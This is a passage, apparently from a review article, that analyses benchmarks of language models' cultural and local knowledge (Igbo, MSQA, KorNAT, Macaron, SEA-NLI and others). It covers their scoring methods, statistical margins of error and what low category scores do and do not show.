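| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 86.6 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.01 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5 | 74.4 | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 46.1 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0 | 28.7 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
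| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 51.5 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8 | 64.8 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

GPT-OSS 20B's multiple-choice scores were low mainly because most of its replies were empty. AfriqueQwen, which had extra training on African languages, did little better on fidelity than general models.

On the 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but wrote a fully correct answer only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. Even small models scored over 96% in English on the multiple-choice version, so the wrong options were probably too easy to rule out. Running the test with the options but without the questions would show how often models can pick the right answer from the options alone.

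### How far to trust the gap

Strict marking probably widened the gap. GPT-4o mini's figures imply that about 170 of its 177 free answers got zero for fidelity, only three got the middle score (for partly accurate or superficial answers) and four got full marks. Gemini got the middle score about twice. The linguist who marked the answers had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and there was no second rater to show whether another linguist would have been as strict.

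The linguist also gave every answer the same score for richness as for fidelity. Uzor and colleagues explain that detail built on a false premise has no depth, which is reasonable, but an accurate answer can still be thin, so the two scores would naturally differ for some answers. For every model, the average for pragmatic fit is also within 0.02 of the midpoint between the averages for fidelity and language, so in practice the test measured those two qualities rather than four.

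Some questions may not work without answer options. One asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death in traditional Igbo belief. Without the list, a model has to guess what kind of answer is required.

The team also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the other seven models' answers. Its scores agreed closely with the linguist's on language (weighted kappa 0.83) but hardly at all on fidelity (0.11), where Gemini averaged 0.57 and the linguist 0.05. The team concludes that model judges cannot assess cultural accuracy. This is probably true of Gemini, which gave few correct answers itself, but the linguist's strictness may again explain part of the difference.

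### Asking in English and in Igbo

To compare languages on the multiple-choice questions, the team used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. If a model got b questions right only in English and c right only in Igbo, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the language made no difference. Gemini's value was 5.14. Seven questions answered correctly only in English and none only in Igbo would give that value, since (7 − 1)² / 7 ≈ 5.14. Every model did significantly worse when the question was in Igbo, even with English instructions.

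For the free answers, the team subtracted each question's Igbo score from its English score. It then drew 59 of these differences at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. It did this 10,000 times and counted the change as significant if the middle 95% of the averages did not include zero.

By this test, asking in Igbo significantly lowered the language scores of five of the eight models and the pragmatic scores of three. Fidelity did not change significantly for six. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models already have gaps in cultural knowledge when asked in English, and that switching to Igbo mainly worsens the writing.

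The first half of this conclusion has good support, since only 4% of the English answers were correct. The second half is less certain, because GPT-4o mini and most of the other models scored so low on fidelity in English that their scores could hardly fall any further. The team recognises this problem for Llama 3 8B Lite, but it applies to most of the models.

Gemini, by contrast, scored higher in Igbo than in English. Its average fidelity was 0.24 in English, 0.58 when only the question was in Igbo, and 0.78 when the instructions were in Igbo too. It may therefore have had knowledge that the English questions did not bring out, as *The Masked Advantage* suggests for other languages.

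In another experiment, the models answered the multiple-choice questions as residents of Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states. Their scores for the two states differed by at most 0.6 points. This doesn't show whether the models know how customs differ between the states, because the correct options were the same for both.

### MSQA: short answers from newer models

*MSQA* tested 21 models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,064 questions, five times each. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has one short answer that should not change over time. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorts the replies into correct, wrong and no answer. The table shows the overall scores by subject, in percent:

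| Subject | Questions | Average of 21 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and values | 189 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 55.7 |
| Language and communication | 220 | 45.2 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
| Social norms and customs | 186 | 42.9 | 67.0 | 54.3 |
| History | 261 | 41.8 | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| Cultural products and symbols | 208 | 41.2 | 66.1 | 55.0 |

The subjects differ by less than 6 points on average, while the best and worst models differ by more than 40. Each subject has only around 200 questions, so a subject with slightly harder questions could easily come last.

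The questions also have three levels of difficulty. The easiest are about things that most people in a culture know, and the hardest are about less visible institutions, history, language or folklore. Eight models averaged 54.7% on the easy and medium questions and 38.9% on the hard ones, partly because the team used results from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao to help assign the levels. The team also flagged questions for possible revision or replacement if these models usually got them right, so the benchmark is probably harder than a random set of questions about the same cultures.

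### Scoring a model that declines to answer

A simple accuracy score treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Counting only attempted questions has the opposite problem, since a model could answer one easy question and score 100%. *MSQA* combines the two, using the same F1 formula as before. The results for five of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Correct when it answered | Overall score |
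|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 49.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 61.2% of the questions. It got 39.5% of all the questions right, or 64.5% of those it answered. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of 39.5% and 64.5%, which is 49.0%. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, although it gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

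If c, w and n are the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers, the formula simplifies to:

score = c / (c + w + n/2)

Declining to answer therefore lowers the score half as much as a wrong answer does, and a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score. A model that scores around 50% gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. Someone asking which document to bring to a government office would probably prefer no answer to one that is wrong three times out of four.

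Models would also need to judge accurately how likely their answers are to be right. When the team asked them to state their confidence, most were right on only 20% to 50% of the answers they rated above 90%.

Frequent non-answers can also look like a lack of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3% in Chinese and 16.9% in Thai, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9% and 51.0%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, and may have declined to answer more often in these languages. People reviewed 600 of the judge's decisions on whether an answer was correct and agreed with 98% of them. But this review did not cover how the judge separated wrong answers from missing ones, and Claude Opus 4.7's score depends heavily on that distinction.

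## What scores by category show and what they hide

Most benchmarks of local knowledge sort their questions into categories, partly so that people who want to improve a model can see where its knowledge of a country is weak. The table compares eight of these benchmarks.

| Test | Source of questions | Who checked them | Format | Scoring | Categories | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
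| Kazakh tests | A community of Kazakh developers | The research team (700 questions) | Four options | Share correct | 3 | Rights and society |
| CitizenQuery-UK | A model, from GOV.UK pages | Three people (100 pairs) | Free answer | Claims compared with a reference | 16 | Not published |
| KorNAT, knowledge part | Graduates, from textbooks | Graduates, in two rounds | Four options | Share correct | 7 | Mathematics, then Korean history |
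| *CARE* | Existing datasets and native speakers | Native speakers | Free answer | Model judge, 1 to 10 | 5 | Literacy (small untuned models) |
| CARB | Cultural guides, a survey, toxic text, idioms | Students | Best of four answers | Share correct | 4 | Values |
| INCLUDE | Local exams | Native speakers | Four options | Share correct | 4 | Cultural, among the regional labels (GPT-4o) |
| LocalBench | Official statistics; a model, from Reddit and news | A smaller model (Reddit and news questions) | Free answer | Model judge; figures within 2% | 7 | Not published |
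| Daisy | A model, from Wikipedia pages | People | Short free answer | Shared words | None found | None found |

The weakest categories have little in common. In the Kazakh study, all three untuned models did worst on rights and society, but two did best on the constitution. In the test of French regions, institutions and governance was the easiest subject. These results don't support a general rule that models know a country's customs better than its laws, or the reverse.

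A low score in a category may come from a coverage gap, chance, a hard subject or questions that few residents could answer. Simple calculations help tell these causes apart.

### Whether a difference could be chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, even if the model knew exactly as much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the size of this effect. For a share of correct answers p on n questions, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the model's true level, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two scores on n questions each, it is:

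√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

When Laiyk and colleagues trained Qwen on their new data, its score on 200 constitution questions rose from 0.520 to 0.670. The standard error of that rise is 0.0485, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.095, so the true rise probably lies between 0.055 and 0.245. Gemma's score on 300 questions about traditions rose from 0.498 to 0.543. With a margin of about 0.080, the true change could be between a loss of 0.035 and a gain of 0.125, so the rise may be due to chance.

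These margins are too cautious, because the formula treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. In fact the tuned and untuned models answered the same ones. A paired analysis looks only at the questions on which they differed. If only the tuned model got b questions right and only the untuned one got c right, the standard error is:

√((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³)

Gemma's rise of about 0.045 amounts to about 14 more correct answers. Suppose tuning corrected 24 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong. The margin of error would be 0.038, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. If tuning had instead corrected 60 answers and made 46 wrong, the net gain would be the same, but the margin of error would be 0.067, which is larger than the rise. The published averages fit both cases, so readers would need the results for each question to tell which is closer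 to the truth. McNemar's test, used in the Igbo benchmark paper to compare languages, relies on the same information.

Research reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that paired analysis can be several times better at detecting real differences, and that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A formula that treats related questions as independent gives margins of error that are too small. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage. CitizenQuery-UK has nine questions per web page. If a test used all nine and the scores within a page had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 1.6 times what the simple formula gives (√(1 + 8 × 0.2)).

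The formula is also unreliable for very small categories, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 29 of the easier questions based on the Korean test CLIcK right. With p = 1, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never get such a question wrong. A more suitable method gives a range of about 88% to 100% for the model's true accuracy.

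Asking each question several times helps only a little, because it averages out the variation in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are in the test. In an example from Miller, collecting four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

The more categories a team compares, the more false alarms it should expect. If tuning changed nothing in 20 independent categories, each would still have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. The team should expect one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Across the 139 narrower subjects in CitizenQuery-UK, it should expect about seven.

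A model's weakest category may have the lowest score only by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in all 20 categories, and each category has 50 questions. On average, its lowest category score will be about 58% and its highest about 82%. Someone who collected more training text for the lowest category would be trying to fix a gap that doesn't exist.

A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Laiyk and colleagues tested three models on three subjects, which makes nine comparisons, so a result should count only if chance would produce it less than about 0.56% of the time. Qwen's rise on the constitution meets this threshold, at about 0.2%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, makes such corrections and paired comparisons automatically, but it needs the results for each question.

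### Hard subjects and missing knowledge

Some subjects are harder than others for every model. In KorNAT, Lee and colleagues' South Korean benchmark, models averaged 0.333 in mathematics and 0.601 in English, but this gap doesn't mean that their training lacked text about Korean mathematics.

Comparing two models on two subjects removes much of this problem:

| | HyperCLOVA X | PaLM 2 | Difference |
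|---|---|---|---|
| Korean history | 0.761 | 0.531 | +0.230 |
| Mathematics | 0.316 | 0.475 | −0.159 |
| Contrast | | | 0.230 − (−0.159) = 0.389 |

Both models answered the same history questions, so the difficulty of those questions largely cancels out in the first row. Subtracting the second row then adjusts for one model being stronger in general. Statisticians call the result a difference in differences. HyperCLOVA X's 0.389 relative advantage in Korean history is better evidence of its local knowledge than either 0.761 or 0.531 alone. If the seven subjects have similar numbers of questions, the margin of error is only about 0.06.

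But the result depends heavily on the subject used for comparison. The contrast falls to 0.237 with science instead of mathematics, and to 0.195 with English. Mathematics probably exaggerates the advantage, because HyperCLOVA X got less than a third of the questions right and its weakness at calculation has nothing to do with Korea. Mathematics questions may also need less reading in Korean, in which case the subtraction doesn't remove all of the benefit of knowing the language well. An advantage of around 0.2 seems more realistic and is still large.

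A benchmark can also separate subject from difficulty by design. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) has 100 question templates with blanks for local details. Each template has labels for one or more of seven types of reasoning, such as causal or mathematical, and one or more of 22 aspects of culture, such as food or funerals. Native speakers in 20 countries filled in the blanks and wrote each question in English and their own language. One template lists four gifts and asks how many would suit a friend's wedding in a given country.

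An invented example shows why both kinds of label are useful. A model gets 80% of everyday questions and 40% of counting questions right, whatever the topic.

| Topic | Everyday questions | Counting questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30 | 10 | 70% |
| Music | 10 | 30 | 50% |

The model scores 20 points lower on music than on food entirely because the questions in the two categories have different mixes of reasoning types. Comparing the categories separately for each type of reasoning would show no gap.

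Counting had a large effect on the actual results. Elsetohy and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 20 of them scored lowest on mathematical reasoning. The five hardest templates all began or ended with a "how many" question. The models averaged 37.5% on the one about wedding gifts, compared with 92.5% on a template about where someone with a particular surname was probably born. A model may correctly identify a clock as a bad present in China and still give the wrong count.

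The design doesn't fully separate culture from reasoning, though. Seven reasoning types and 22 cultural aspects make 154 combinations, and 100 templates can hardly cover them evenly, even with several labels each. Naming, the easiest aspect, averaged 92.5%, the same as the surname template, so it may contain only that template. The lowest averages, for objects and units (52.9%) and music and art (54.0%), may also partly reflect the templates in them. Comparing one template across the 20 countries would test coverage more cleanly, since only the local facts change and the reasoning stays the same.

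*Macaron* also shows how much answering habits affect a score. It turns each multiple-choice question into one true and one false statement. On single statements, open models averaged 56.6%, slightly better than guessing. When a model had to judge both statements correctly, the average fell to 18.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that calls every statement true gets half of them right but no complete pairs, and many of the open models probably had a similar habit. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 86.5%, with its reasoning mode on. There appear to be no published *Macaron* scores for models released in 2026.

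### What local people know

A score of 40% means something different if most residents know the answers than if hardly any do. In *CARE*, native speakers knew most of the Japanese norms but few of the Japanese entities. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, scored 6.17 out of 10 on the entities and 4.77 on the norms, so it did worse on the things that people in Japan expect one another to know.

A model can score lower in a category where it needs less improvement. Comparing its scores with those of people who took the same test can show this. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions about film directors right and 60% of questions about table manners. If residents get 30% and 95%, the model is 10 points ahead of them on directors and 35 points behind on manners.

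This reasoning works less well for institutional knowledge. Few people know the income limit for a benefit by heart, which is why they ask. A question can be important even if residents score low on it, so a better standard is what an adviser, or a resident with a search engine and enough time, can find out.

Low human scores can also be a sign of faulty questions. In *Macaron*, three native speakers who had not written the questions answered all of them, and all three chose the same option 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the country. When they disagreed with the answer key, the team discussed the question and sometimes changed the key. Without such a check, readers can't tell whether a category's low score comes from ambiguous questions or a coverage gap.

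### Weighting categories by use

An overall score depends on how much each category counts. The table compares two invented models under two sets of weights. With equal weights, each category counts for a third of the total. The weights by use are based on the assumption that 70% of residents' questions are about procedures, 20% about history and 10% about the arts.

| | Procedures | History | Arts | Equal weights | Weights by use |
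|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 70% | 73% | 77% |

A public office that went by the equal weights would choose the model that gets four in ten questions about procedures wrong.

Few benchmarks weight their categories by use. In *CARE*, every category counts equally. CARB's overall score is a weighted average of its four domains, but Zhang and colleagues had different numbers of questions about values in each language, so the weights partly reflect what material was available. In CitizenQuery-UK, a topic's weight depends on how many pages GOV.UK has about it, because Majithia and colleagues generated the same number of questions from each page. A complicated tax rule for a few companies may take up many pages and so count for more than passport renewal, which has a single page that millions of people use.

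The questions people actually ask can also be surprising. Majithia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in Ontario, Canada, in which most questions to public information services were about things like recreation and leisure, which have little to do with government. The logs of a public chatbot would give more current weights. But the weights shouldn't depend only on frequency, since a wrong answer about an appeal deadline can do far more harm than several about a swimming pool's opening hours.

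### Southeast Asia: checking a diagnosis

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most papers in trying to explain low category scores. Its benchmark has 2,160 sentence pairs about eight Southeast Asian countries, in English and a language of each country. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, he did not buy bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

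GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs from Wikipedia topics, and 27 native speakers reviewed them. About a third of the pairs form a hard set, which GPT-5.2 rewrote until two simpler programs got them wrong. The team tested 17 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the hard set, average F1 scores were about 72% to 78% for musical instruments, cuisine and landmarks, but 58% to 62% for languages and for science and technology.

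Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that models do worse on subjects that need more detailed knowledge. Chance may explain part of the difference between subjects. If the ten categories were equal in size, each would have about 72 hard pairs. A model with a true accuracy of 70% in every category would then typically score about 17 points higher in its best category than in its worst. Averaging over 17 models reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, because they all answered the same pairs.

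The category names are also a poor guide to what a model doesn't know. Science and technology includes the telephone company Singtel, the television channel AXN and the Indonesian newspaper Kompas, so adding physics textbooks to the training data would probably not raise the low score.

To find the cause of the errors, the team compared each model's answers in the two languages:

| English | Local language | Team's explanation | Share of cases, by model |
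|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Missing cultural knowledge | 8% to 26% |
| Right | Wrong | Weak understanding of the local language | 3% to 31% |
| Wrong | Right | Knowledge not available in English, or lost in translation | 3% to 8% |

This check is useful and needs no new questions. But a model can also fail in both languages because it reasons badly or the answer key is wrong.

Another of the team's experiments gives some reason to doubt that missing knowledge is the main cause. When Gemma 3 27B was given a summary of the topic and told to adopt the local culture's perspective, its score on the hard set in the local languages rose only from 76.9% to 77.6%. If the model had mostly lacked facts, the summary should have corrected many more errors, unless it left out the relevant facts. On the other pairs, the same help raised the score from 87.2% to 90.0%.

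Some hard pairs may be debatable. In a published example, a customer at a food cart selling north-eastern Thai dishes asks for extra crunchy greens and ginger. According to the answer key, this implies that the customer asks for cabbage and ginger. A Thai reader may take the cabbage for granted, but a careful model could reasonably answer that it isn't implied. Rewriting pairs until other programs fail is likely to produce more debatable pairs, as well as more that require local knowledge.

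### Patterns across countries

A model can get many separate facts about food right and still have a poor representation of how cuisines relate to one another. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests how well models capture such relationships in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. The researchers asked eight models the same question about each of 170 countries. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every possible answer, rather than marking the answers, and used these probabilities to calculate how similar any two countries were according to that model.

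Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns the resulting map contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much countries share them. Currency should have many patterns, with little sharing between countries. Religion should have few patterns, with countries in separate groups. Food should have many patterns but also clusters of countries with similar dishes.

All eight models treated each country's dishes as unrelated to its neighbours', as if food were as specific to a country as currency. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the Abu Dhabi university's account of the study, describes this as evidence that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels. Larger models were not reliably better, and Llama 8B did better than the 70B version.

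The evidence for a failure is weaker than it sounds. The reference was a survey in which 80 people, five from each of 16 regions, ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They too put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, and only convenience foods near the common end. The survey also measured expectations, which may differ from how much cuisines overlap.

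The researchers then had six models recommend recipes to simulated users in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which did well on the new measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which did well on older tests of facts. With so few models, the gap could reflect some other difference between the two families. Seven volunteers who read a sample of the conversations found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

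Information about cultural similarities could help a model guess sensibly about a place with little text of its own. It doesn't help with passport fees or voting rules, where a guess based on a neighboring country is the error to avoid.

### Choosing a remedy

Asking the same questions in several ways can help developers decide what to fix. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions about Japan right when they are in Japanese but don't name the country, 70 when they name it, and 95 when the model also receives a page with the answer. Of the 50 questions it first got wrong, it had the knowledge for about 20 but didn't use it, lacked the facts for about 25, and failed on 5 for some other reason.

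Models often have cultural knowledge that they don't use. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in most of the models tested, accuracy differed by more than 10% depending on whether the question stated the cultural context. For example, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

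The table matches such results to remedies:

| Result | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is within the margin of error, or native speakers dispute the answers | The test | More or better questions |
| Naming the country corrects the answer | Knowledge the model doesn't use | Instruction or preference tuning |
| Supplying a page corrects the answer, and the fact is obscure or changes often | A missing or outdated fact | Retrieval |
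| The model fails in every language on things most residents know | A coverage gap | More text in pretraining |
| The model fails even with the right page | Weak language skills or reasoning | More text in the language, or a stronger model |

Improving the test is often the easiest place to start. When scores are around 50%, each category needs about 770 questions to reduce the margin of error on an unpaired difference to 5 points. Publishing the result for each question takes almost no extra work and may make a much smaller test sufficient.

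Preference tuning and further training on local text can both raise a score, so their effects are easy to confuse. In *CARE*, preference tuning added only about half a point to Llama 3.1 8B's score on Japanese culture, which started at 2.63 out of 10. A version trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69 before preference tuning and 6.01 after. Scores were higher with the extra text in every category, including norms, where the score rose from 2.47 to 5.47. That version had also had instruction tuning in Japanese, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. Even so, preference data alone would probably be a waste of money for a team whose model starts at 2.63.

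Retrieval suits questions about fees, deadlines and local statistics, provided the software finds the right page. Unwritten customs may have no such page and little text to add to pretraining, so native speakers may have to write the material first.
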